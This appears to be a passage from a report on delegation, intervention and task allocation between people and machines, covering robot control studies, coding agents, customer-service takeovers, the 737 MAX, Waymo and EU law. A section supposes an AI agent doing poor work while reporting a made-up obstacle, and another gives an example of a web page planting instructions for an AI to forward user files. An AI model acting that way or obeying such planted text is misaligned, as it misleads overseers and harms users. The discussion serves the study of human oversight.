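This is weaker support than it appears because Furukawa assumed much of the answer in his model. He assumed that operators take longer to decide when they have more options and that they have to step in more often with eight robots than with four. For an operator who sets waypoints for a chosen group of robots, for example, he set the probability of having to step in at 0.4 with eight robots and 0.2 with four. When the estimates for two of the interfaces came out far too low, he changed their assumed probabilities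 and the fit improved. The model shows that the explanation is coherent, but something else could have removed the benefit.

Parasuraman was cautious about what the experiments had established. *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007), a design proposal he co-wrote, describes RoboFlag as a partial validation on a relatively simple task. The proposal names two possible problems for delegation interfaces, uneven mental workload and the time taken to switch between tasks, and calls for tests in realistic military scenarios.

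### When no play fits

RoboFlag's designers knew the game in advance and could write plays for it. In the field, an operator will sometimes face a situation that no play fits, or that the nearest play fits only roughly. A rough fit may be more dangerous than none, because the operator can easily call the play anyway. An operator who relies on plays may also check them less closely and be out of practice at controlling the machine by hand.

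Later studies offer only limited evidence on this. In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) had six pairs of young men share a group of simulated drones. The pairs dealt with high-value targets, tracked military vehicles, marked civilian ones and answered chat messages. They controlled the drones by hand in some trials, had extra tools for managing the cameras in others, and had plays in the rest. The researchers expected plays to help only as far as they suited the task. Plays produced the most accurate work and the best overall score.

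But the missions took place around a point of interest and a route, and Playbook's plays are well suited to watching points and roads. The study therefore supports using plays that fit the mission, but it provides little evidence about how well plays work when they don't fit. The participants were also a narrow group who all played video games for at least ten hours a week and had never flown a drone or any other aircraft.

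In *How different delegation forms can preserve control in Human Machine Teams* (2023), people worked with an AI partner in a simulated kitchen and directed it through single tasks, plays or goals. The study deliberately impaired the partner's abilities to varying degrees. Each form of command had its own strengths and weaknesses, and the study recommends research into which form suits which kind of impairment. Plays, the middle level of command, are therefore not automatically the safest choice when a machine is not working as it should.

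### From a table row to a requirement

Playbook lets the person choose a level, but a designer still has to work out where in a task the person will need to give commands. Johnson and colleagues developed the interdependence analysis table for this. Each row lists one step of the task and what it requires, such as sensing something, making a decision or lifting a weight.

The designer first treats the robot as the performer of the step and the person as its support, and rates both with a colour. The designer then swaps them and rates them again. The colours have different meanings for the two positions:

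| Colour | The performer | The supporting member |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the step | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but too little | Must supply what is missing |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

A robot that sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug is rated yellow for that step. A robot that can lift 50 pounds is rated orange for a heavier load, and one that cannot open a door is rated red for that step.

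The robot from Terrence Fong's thesis, which asked its operator whether it could drive over an obstacle, shows how a row turns into a requirement. The robot judges obstacles unreliably, so as performer it is yellow. The person can make those judgements more reliable and is yellow as support. The designer now decides whether to use that help, since the table lists options and does not choose between them. If the answer is yes, three requirements follow:

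1. The person cannot judge an obstacle without seeing it, so the robot has to show it (observability).
2. The person's judgement is useless unless it can change where the robot goes, so the robot has to accept it as a command (directability).
3. The person cannot watch every metre of the route, so the robot has to ask before it drives on (predictability).

Fong met the requirements with a question on a handheld device, but other designs could also have met them. If the person had been rated red, this step would not have required directability, and the designer would have had to improve the robot's own judgement.

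As with the guide dog, a solution can create new needs. For instance, a person who answers the robot's questions has to be free to answer them. Johnson and colleagues therefore tell designers to review the table after every change.

### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

The hose task was part of the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Johnson and colleagues used the table to prepare for the competition as part of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) team. The simulated robot, called Atlas, had to connect the hose to a spigot and turn a valve, and also had to walk over rough ground and drive a car. Each team attempted five versions of each task, with 30 minutes per attempt, and did not know the details in advance.

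DARPA limited how much data a team could send and receive, saying it wanted to encourage autonomous robots. IHMC accepted a penalty for using more data and kept the operator closely involved. The table helped the team decide where the operator's involvement justified the penalty. The robot had to balance without help, so the team worked hard to make its walking reliable. The team left recognising the hose to the operator and never wrote software to do it.

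To give the robot the operator's knowledge of the hose, the team used a virtual hose, which the operator dragged on the screen until it lined up with the real one. The robot then used the virtual hose's position to plan where to step and stand. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose visibly slid away from the real one, and the operator could drag it back. The operator did this 34 times over five runs.

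Dragging the virtual hose is an unusual kind of command because it corrects the robot's information and leaves the robot to act on the correction. When a machine's plan is sound but its information is wrong, this can take much less work than commanding each movement, because one correction improves every later step that depends on it.

### Why the fixed script failed

The table also shows why the team's fixed script for grasping the hose kept failing. The robot did not position its hand reliably, so some replays would miss, and neither the robot nor the operator could catch the miss while the script ran.

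The first fix let the operator step through the script with a preview, which met the need for observability and predictability. In the table's terms, it used the operator's ability to verify the grasp but not to improve the hand's position.

The second repair added directability, through three options that each deal with a different fault:

- If the hand is slightly off, the operator changes the movement.
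- If the fingers slipped, the operator repeats it.
- If the robot is already where the step would take it, the operator skips it.

The script had in effect become a play, a standard sequence that the person could adjust to the circumstances.

In the competition, the operator intervened in half of the 50 scripts, so the fixed version would probably have failed often there too. However, some interventions were only pauses to check progress. Eight scripts failed, and the operator recovered from all eight by retrying, adjusting or using another approach.

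The driving task gave an example of a command that did not fit the situation. The car ran off the road on a sharp turn and had to back up to avoid a building. The team's automatic routine for shifting into reverse failed because the jolt had moved the robot out of position in its seat. The operator could see the problem and had other ways to work the gear lever, so the run continued.

IHMC came first of the nine teams in the published results, with 52 of a possible 60 points. The runner-up, Worcester Polytechnic Institute, scored 39. The two teams' robots had 12 falls each, which fits Johnson and colleagues' account that their team succeeded by recovering well, not by avoiding trouble. The penalty for involving the operator also seems to have been small, since only three of the other eight teams did better on data use.

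However, this is one team's account of its own success, and nobody ran the same robot and operator with the fixed scripts under competition conditions for comparison. The teams also differed in their walking software, the skill of their operators and much else, and any of these differences could explain the gap. The strongest evidence is the sequence of repairs, because the team changed the script in stages while the robot and the task stayed largely the same. But Johnson and colleagues give no failure rates for the two earlier versions.

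### Commands in ordinary language

The operators of Playbook and Atlas gave commands through menus, maps and virtual objects, which limited what they could ask for. People command today's AI agents in ordinary language and can move between levels from one sentence to the next. A programmer can tell a coding agent to rename a variable, give it a numbered list of steps, or ask it to make a program run faster. The programmer can also set a policy, such as never deleting a file without asking.

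*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. Users have been giving it larger commands. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who had made at least one request that software estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. About 27% of users had "skills", which are reusable instructions for complex workflows and closely resemble plays. More than 10% ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors.

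The RoboFlag result is only a loose guide to whether flexible commands help less as one programmer directs more coding agents, because a robot in a fast game needs attention within seconds and a coding agent can usually wait. The programmer's burden is more likely to come from reading and checking what several agents have produced.

People still give small commands to machines that can carry out large ones. Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected real sessions between open-source programmers and coding agents in a dataset called SWE-chat. According to Johnston and colleagues, users corrected the agents substantially, and the sessions often differed from the way benchmarks test such agents. A typical coding benchmark gives the agent one complete task description and grades the result, so it cannot measure how well the agent takes a correction halfway through, which is a serious gap.

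### Ambiguous and conflicting instructions

Menus prevent many misunderstandings that ordinary language allows. If a user tells an agent to "clean up this folder", the agent could delete everything and still be following the literal instruction. A human assistant would rely on what Miller calls the backplane and probably remove the duplicates or ask what the user meant.

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. In the 2025 versions, the company asked models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording.

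This approach treats a command as strong but possibly incomplete evidence of what a person wants. With the messy folder, the right action would depend on how much harm a wrong guess could do. The agent could move old files to an archive without asking, because the user can easily move them back, but it should ask before deleting anything for good.

An agent's instructions can conflict because they usually come from several sources. The company that made the model sets rules, a developer who builds a product on the model adds more, and the user makes requests. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked these sources in a "chain of command", with OpenAI's rules first, then the developer's, then the user's requests. If a developer restricts an assistant to questions about cooking and a user asks for tax advice, the restriction prevails. When two instructions have the same rank, the later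 one normally replaces the earlier one.

An agent may come across text that is worded as a command but whose writer has no right to direct the agent. For example, a web page may contain an instruction for AI systems to forward the user's files to a stranger. These versions of the Model Spec therefore gave text found this way no authority by default, and the agent was to treat it as information.

This ranking differs from the way Miller's network system combined the wishes of several commanders. Those commanders expressed their priorities as numbers, which a program can average. A language model cannot average an instruction to answer in French with one to answer in English. A ranking settles such conflicts, but only if the model notices the conflict and correctly identifies the source of each instruction.

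Leaving more to a model's judgement can also make its behaviour harder to assess. Users can learn to expect the ways in which a machine fails when it follows instructions literally. A machine that interprets its instructions will handle more cases well, but when it departs from a request, the user may find it hard to tell whether it interpreted the request sensibly, made a mistake or simply disobeyed.

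### Commands accepted but not carried out

Delegation depends on the subordinate's duty to comply or report. In 2014 Miller thought machines were more dependable than people in one respect. They had never, "to date at least", tried to mislead a supervisor by pretending to follow orders while pursuing other ends, as a human subordinate may.

His qualification matters more for a machine that interprets its instructions. A drone sent to a waypoint has little room to falsely report success, since the operator can see whether it arrived. An agent given a large goal chooses its own method and writes its own report, so it could in principle do poor work and blame an obstacle that does not exist.

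The person could learn little from a single failure, because difficult work often fails for honest reasons too. An open refusal would be easier to deal with, because the person could then explain the purpose of the work, change the task or drop it.

IHMC's operator recovered from all eight failed scripts because each failure was visible. If the robot missed the hose, the operator could see the hose still on the table and try again. A person who received weak work and a made-up obstacle would have no such sign of failure, and might conclude that the idea was bad.

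## Stopping, correcting and taking over from a running machine

A command can turn out to be wrong after the machine has started, or the machine may carry out a good command badly. People can intervene in four ways. With approval, the machine proposes an action and waits for the person to agree. With a veto, it goes ahead unless the person stops it. In a correction, the person changes what the machine is doing and it continues the task, as when the hose robot's operator edited its scripts. In a takeover, the person does the rest of the work. Escalation is the transfer of a case from machine to person, and either can start it.

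| Intervention | If the person does nothing | What it takes in attention | What it takes in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The machine waits | A decision about every action, including harmless ones | Work stands still until the person answers |
| Veto | The machine goes ahead | Steady watching, or an alert that works | The person must act before the damage is done |
| Correction | The machine keeps to its course | Enough understanding to know what would be better | Little, if the machine can work on meanwhile |
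| Takeover | The machine carries on, or stops if it has given up | Full attention, and knowledge of what has happened so far | Catching up comes before any useful work |

If the person supervising a machine is distracted, a machine that needs approval will not act, but one that acts unless vetoed will go ahead. Yet the two arrangements are adjacent, at levels five and six, on the ten-level scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000.

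A veto or takeover succeeds only if the person has enough time:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the machine to stop < time until the damage is done

Designers can use better displays and controls to shorten the time a person needs to intervene. They can also lengthen the time available, which is often easier. For example, an email program can hold each message for ten seconds after the user presses "send", so the user can cancel it without having to react faster.

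### Approval can become a habit

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask the user before each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But when the agent presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them. A plan gives the user more to disagree with, and one decision about it covers many later actions.

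Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The decline over a session may also be partly due to who got that far, since people who click quickly reach the fiftieth request sooner. Even so, 17% is a poor result for the early part of a session, when testers had seen few requests.

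A software filter blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The human testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so asking people to check what it let through would have added very little. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison. It also does not report how many harmless commands the filter would have blocked in the same test, which matters because a filter that blocked everything would score 100%.

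Many users had already found ways around the requests, and about a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. In August 2026 Anthropic made the filter the default for individual and team subscribers. If the filter blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. People may read these rarer requests more carefully, but the experiment did not test this.

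### Letting the agent run and interrupting it

Users also require approval less often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

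Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but users who do not approve actions beforehand have more to interrupt, so a higher rate of interruption does not necessarily mean they are watching more closely. The data also cannot show how often people should have interrupted but did not.

People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude itself classified these reasons, and Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying sessions to check the classifications.

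Programmers have one more chance to intervene when they review finished code before merging it into a project. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a tracking page, found a human reviewer for 55.7% of 230 merged contributions by agents in May and early June 2026, and for 45.5% of 268 in a later sample. About half the contributions in each sample were therefore merged without a recorded human review. The samples are small and the mix of agents may have changed, so the drop between them may not be a trend.

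### Taking over customer service chats at Alibaba

Taking over from a machine is more work than approving what it does, because the person has to finish what the machine started. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied takeovers in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, a field experiment on Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The experiment covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024.

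For two weeks, all the workers handled their own chats. For the next 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers also supervised an AI agent that answered customers with standard problems, while the other 345 worked as before. Only 5.8% of all chats were standard enough for the agent to handle.

Workers had about three chats open at once, so they could not watch the agent constantly. Two programs also monitored each chat, one for frustration in the customer's messages and the other for requests that the agent could not handle. Either program could pass the chat to the worker, who could also step in unprompted. Once the worker took over, they finished the chat.

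Overall, chats became about 3% shorter. Average customer ratings did not change significantly, and neither did the share of customers who came back within seven days about the same problem. But ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale in the standard chats and rose by 0.091 points in the chats that the agent never handled. Workers with an agent switched away from these harder chats less often, which probably explains the improvement.

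Wang and colleagues then asked which takeovers had worked. They paired each of 11,069 chats the agent had started with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled from the beginning.

| What started the takeover | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities (technical) | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
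| Software detected frustration or doubt (emotional) | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.928 |
| The worker stepped in (human-initiated) | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points, on weak evidence | Down 0.524 |
| Nothing; the agent finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear difference | Down 0.858 |

The durations in the table are converted from the study's logarithmic estimates. Wang and colleagues read those estimates directly as percentages, which gives 40.8% for emotional escalations and 64.6% for chats without a takeover.

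Quality did not fall after technical escalations. The customer waited longer, but the worker could do things the agent couldn't. Every measure got worse after emotional escalations.

In the last row, customers gave low ratings to chats that the agent finished alone, although they came back no more often than customers who had dealt with a person. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to how the agent communicated. If they are right, some of the damage in the other rows may also come from the agent's manner, whatever the worker did afterwards.

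### Why the emotional takeovers went badly

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to timing and effort. Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, when the customer was already angry, while technical and human-initiated ones came much earlier.

Workers also sent fewer messages after an emotional escalation (8.9 on average) than after a technical one (10.0) or after stepping in themselves (9.9). A language model used to grade the transcripts rated workers as proactive in 44% of emotional cases and about 57% of the others, but its ratings showed no difference in empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less hard when a chat looks beyond repair, and they compare this to learned helplessness, in which people or animals stop trying after repeated failure.

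This explanation is reasonable, but one message fewer is a small difference. An angry customer may also end the chat early, which would reduce the worker's messages even if the worker tried just as hard. Pay may also have contributed. Workers earned a quality bonus on the chats reserved for people, but their pay for standard chats appears to have depended only on volume, so they would have lost little pay by giving up on one. That cannot explain why they did less after one kind of escalation than another.

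The matching has a more serious limit. Wang and colleagues matched chats by how they started, using the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the first message, and the records of the customer and worker. But a chat counted as an emotional escalation only if the customer later became frustrated. The matched human chats had no such requirement, and most of those customers may have stayed calm. The comparison therefore sets chats that had already gone wrong against a mixture of good and bad ones, so the escalated chats would have lower ratings even if the agent and the takeover had done no harm.

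The same problem affects human-initiated escalations, because workers chose which chats to take over and may have picked those they thought they could save. Alibaba's records also do not show which of these takeovers were about technical problems and which were about emotional ones.

The difference between the two falls in rating could be due to chance. Few customers leave ratings, so the estimate of 0.928 is based on 446 rated chats and the estimate of 0.524 on 418. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between them is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The difference in repeat contacts is clearer, at more than three times its standard error.

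The random assignment of workers gives good evidence that the agent lowered ratings in standard chats and raised them slightly elsewhere. The claim that early takeovers work better is plausible but untested. Alibaba could test it by having the monitoring software hand over similar chats at random times.

### An override that came too late

Machines often fail in circumstances that their supervisors rarely meet. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, examined 189 software incidents involving automation and found that people had to intervene in 75% of them. The true share may be lower, because people seldom report faults that automation fixes by itself. Nash also cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that fixing a system is likely to take more knowledge than running it normally.

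The Boeing 737 MAX, which Shneiderman used as a warning about automation, is a case where pilots had little time to correct a machine. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software called MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down whenever a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and on both flights the sensor was wrong.

The pilots could correct the software with a thumb switch that tilted the tail back, but the software could start again five seconds after they released the switch. They could also take over by flipping two cutout switches that disconnected the tail's motor and then turning a wheel by hand.

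According to the final report of Indonesia's accident investigators, the captain of the first flight, Lion Air 610, corrected the software more than 20 times, but the crew never used the cutout switches. The day before, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, worked out in time that they needed the switches, used them and landed safely.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. The Lion Air crew faced a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings at the same time. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

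The second crew, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, did use the switches, which Boeing had by then told airlines about. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, MCAS first moved the tail at 05:40:00 and the first officer called for the switches at 05:40:35. The switches stopped the motor but left the tail tilted. The aircraft was flying very fast with its engines still near take-off power, and the pilots could not move the tail by hand. They then apparently restored power to the motor. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed less than four minutes after the system's first tail movement.

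American investigators later objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Flying more slowly would have made the wheel easier to turn. But the crew had to undo what the machine had already done as well as stop it. Boeing's redesign, which the US regulator approved in November 2020, relies less on the pilots. The software now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the reading is high, and cannot tilt the tail further than the pilots can counter with the control column.

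### When police direct a driverless car

A driverless car also has to take direction from people outside the team. Police officers, for example, have authority over the car but, unlike the pilots in the cockpit, have no controls.

On November 6, 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco while it cleared debris. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes how a driverless Waymo car approached the stopped traffic and edged towards a gap near the patrol cars. An officer swerved into the gap to block it, and the car eventually stayed in line. The patrol and Waymo were not in contact before or after the incident.

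Human drivers understand a row of patrol cars across the road as an order to wait, without being told. The Waymo seems to have treated it as an obstacle it could drive around. The officers could not give the car an order it would recognise, so they blocked it.

Five days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the department said it acted because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Three had done so on November 5, and similar incidents had occurred on May 18. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

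In May, a Waymo drove through a construction zone with a passenger inside. He told ABC7 Los Angeles that a patrol car chased them amid shouts of "Stop Waymo", and that the Waymo kept driving out of the zone and left the freeway at an exit (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that Waymo must show its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it can return to the freeways.

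California already had rules for directing such cars from outside. Since July 1, 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has let emergency officials send a company a geofencing message, an electronic order that marks an area on a map as closed. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, according to the bill summary published by Plural Policy. Each car must also have a two-way voice link so officials nearby can talk to a remote human operator.

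Companies that operate autonomous vehicles in California must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Khorrami Martinez (2026) writes in *California AB 1777*, a law firm's guide, that the person who answers must be able to immobilise, move or direct the vehicle. The statute (FindLaw, *California Code, Vehicle Code*) covers only vehicles with no human operator on board and exempts heavy commercial vehicles from some of its requirements.

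The two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction, so a car in heavy traffic may take longer to leave. Two minutes is fast enough to keep cars away from a large fire, but it would have been too slow on Interstate 280, where the officers had seconds to close the gap. Even a call answered in 30 seconds would probably have come too late unless the car had already stopped. In such encounters, the car itself has to recognise what the officers want.

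### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, intervene in its operation, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

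A stop control like the 737 MAX's cutout switches would not meet the "safe state" requirement, because the switches halted the motor but left the aircraft in danger. The article also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses.

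Article 14 sets no time limit for an intervention and no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, so a provider could argue that an approval button is enough. The results from Claude Code's testers suggest that regulators should ask for evidence that people using the button stop bad actions.

The article would not directly cover most of the cases above. Aircraft and cars come under separate European safety laws, and ordinary shopping chats and coding assistants are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

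Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 applies to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the duty may begin later than the 2024 text provides.

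## Task allocation: who does what, and who decides

Task allocation is the decision about which team member does which task. It usually comes earlier than stopping or correcting a machine, which changes work already under way. A team has to settle who is better at the task, who makes the decision, and when it can change, though people often consider only the first question. For example, a hospital's software may read certain scans better than its doctors do, but the hospital may still let the doctors choose which scans the software reads and revisit the arrangement only once a year.

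Alibaba decided beforehand which customer service chats its AI agent would start, but the monitoring software or the worker could still change the allocation during a chat.

### Fixed lists of strengths

The simplest way to allocate tasks is to follow a list. In 1951 a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts published a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each do better. Engineers know the list as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising and using judgement, while machines are better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine tasks and doing many things at once. A designer who follows such a list decides the whole allocation before the work begins, and the people doing the work cannot change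 it.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who are sceptical of schemes for allocating functions, report that Fitts's group recognised that a proper comparison would need measurements of how people and machines perform particular tasks. They quote a 1985 assessment by Price, who found that allocation methods were still hard to apply. The methods assumed a lot of data on human performance, adjusted to the conditions of each new design. Designers seldom have such data for a system not yet built.

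Lists of who does what also go out of date as AI improves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems passed expert scores between 2023 and 2026 on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, software engineering tests and structured medical diagnosis. The length of the tasks these systems could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. Progress was uneven, so a system might beat an expert on one question and fail on the next. A list that assigns whole subjects to people or machines is too coarse to capture this variation.

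### Levels of automation

The ten-level scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens treats automation as a matter of degree rather than a choice between person and machine. At level one the computer gives no help; at level four it suggests one option; at level seven it acts and then informs the person; at level ten it does everything and ignores the person. Parasuraman and his co-authors also applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A radar system can therefore rate high on gathering information and low on choosing an action.

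The best argument for the scale is that it helps designers predict problems. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people do worse when the automation failed. This decline was most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing actions. That finding can help an engineer decide whether software should only point out that two aircraft are on a collision course or also select the turn that avoids it.

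In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues object to relying too heavily on the idea of levels. They name function allocation, supervisory control, adaptive automation and adjustable autonomy among the approaches that use levels to rate the machine and divide up the work. Like the older model of supervisory control, a level leaves out how the person and the machine rely on each other.

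In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon criticised management theories that took a known set of tasks and sorted them into jobs. Sorting is easy only if the effort one task takes does not depend on who does the others, and in joint activity it usually does. For example, if IHMC's team had left either the robot or the operator to place the robot's hand on the hose alone, it would have lost the other's help.

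Both sides have a point, because they have different work in mind. Levels suit a single decision that either party could make, such as whether to turn an aircraft, but they are little help with the hose. Allocation works best on a set of separate items, such as photographs to label, where each item can go to either party without affecting the rest. Most experiments on delegation use sets of this kind.

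### Adaptive and adaptable allocation

An allocation that can change during the work is adaptive if the system changes it and adaptable if the person does. Playbook, which lets an operator hand over a whole play or control single movements, is adaptable. Most modern cars contain examples of every kind:

| Allocation | Who can change it on the road | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nobody | An automatic gearbox with no manual mode | It cannot respond to unusual conditions |
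| Adaptable | The driver | Cruise control | The driver has to notice the need and act, perhaps when already busy |
| Adaptive | The car | Automatic emergency braking | The change can take the driver by surprise |

Adaptive allocation is hard to avoid when the person has no time to decide or may be unconscious. In other cases, the choice depends on whether the person or the system is better at noticing that the allocation should change.

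A trivia tournament gives some evidence about how well people notice when an AI teammate is unreliable. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues put 23 experienced players into nine teams, and each team picked two AI teammates for every game from a pool of 16. A moderator read out questions whose clues went from hard to easy, and any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earned ten points. A wrong one shut the whole team out of the question and could lose it five points. One AI interrupted early with "Willy Wonka" and reported 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

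Teams changed the allocation by muting an AI teammate between questions, which stopped it from answering for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have without muting. Together, these teams gained 79% of the points they could have gained by muting with perfect foresight. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and missed correct answers its AIs would have given.

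The timing of the mutings was much worse. Only 9% came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. But the best moment was judged with knowledge of every future answer. A team that starts a game knowing little about an AI has to see some mistakes before it can reasonably mute the AI, so some lateness was unavoidable. The early mutings missed the best moment by more than the late ones did, almost ten questions out of twenty on average.

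### When an AI delegates to people

The tournament teams made one allocation decision that covered many questions, but a team can also allocate each item separately. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested who should decide how each item is allocated.

In August 2018 the researchers recruited 449 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to identify the object or animal in each of 100 photographs, choosing from ten possible answers. One group worked alone. Another could press a button to delegate a photograph to an AI, the image classifier GoogLeNet Inception v3, but did not see its answer. The researchers told this group how accurate the AI was, and paid five cents for every correct answer, whether it came from the person or the AI.

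A good rule for either party is to do the task if certain of the answer and to delegate it if not. Handing over a task that one would have got wrong can never make the result worse, even if the partner is poor. More generally, the effect of delegation on accuracy is:

gain = share of tasks handed over × (receiver's accuracy on those tasks − sender's accuracy on those tasks)

The gain from delegating depends on how accurate each partner is on the cases handed over, not on their average ability. Suppose someone hands 30 of 100 photographs to a partner. If they would have got 40% of those 30 right and the partner gets 70% right, the team's overall accuracy rises by nine percentage points, even if the partner is worse on the other 70 photographs.

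The classifier could follow the rule because it gave each possible answer a score that estimated the chance that the answer was right. If its highest score for a photograph was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, it delegated the photograph to a person.

| Arrangement | Photographs identified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
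| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Ceiling, if the right partner had always answered | 89.9% |

People scored only 2.3 points higher when they could delegate than when they worked alone, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). They would have done better by delegating every photograph, which would have scored 77.0%. The AI gained ten points when it delegated, and only three of the 146 pairings of the AI with one person did worse than the AI alone.

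The AI got 23 photographs wrong, and the average person got about 13 of those right, so perfect delegation could have added about 13 points to the AI's 77% accuracy. The AI's delegation added about ten. If people had got the same photographs wrong as the AI, delegation could not have raised accuracy above 77%.

The 146 people in the experiment each classified all 100 photographs, and the researchers worked out afterwards which of their answers the AI would have used. This means that nobody received work from the AI. Someone who received only the photographs that were too difficult for the AI might concentrate harder, or might tire and guess. The classifier's estimate of its own accuracy was also unusually good. Its scores implied that it would get 76.9% of the photographs right, and it got 77%.

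### Why people delegated badly

The people might not have worked out a good rule for delegating, might have disliked using the AI, or might have lacked metaknowledge (knowing how likely one's own answer is to be right). Fügener and colleagues tested these explanations on another 453 people, who rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group could delegate as before. They advised a second group to delegate whenever their certainty was below 4. For a third group, the software delegated those photographs automatically.

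Accuracy was 74.8% with free choice, 76.7% with the advice and 77.5% with enforcement. The 2.7-point gain from enforcement was barely statistically significant and only raised the teams to the accuracy of the AI working alone. The gain from advice could be due to chance.

People delegated 13% of photographs when they chose freely and 34% when given the advice, so they understood the rule and were willing to use it. But the extra delegation achieved little. By the formula above, the AI was only about 13 points more accurate than people on the extra photographs that enforcement sent to it.

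Fügener and colleagues attribute people's poor delegation to weak metaknowledge. For photographs that most people identified correctly, average certainty rose with accuracy. For the 41 harder ones, which fewer than 70% of people identified correctly, average certainty had no clear relation to accuracy, so people delegated them almost at random.

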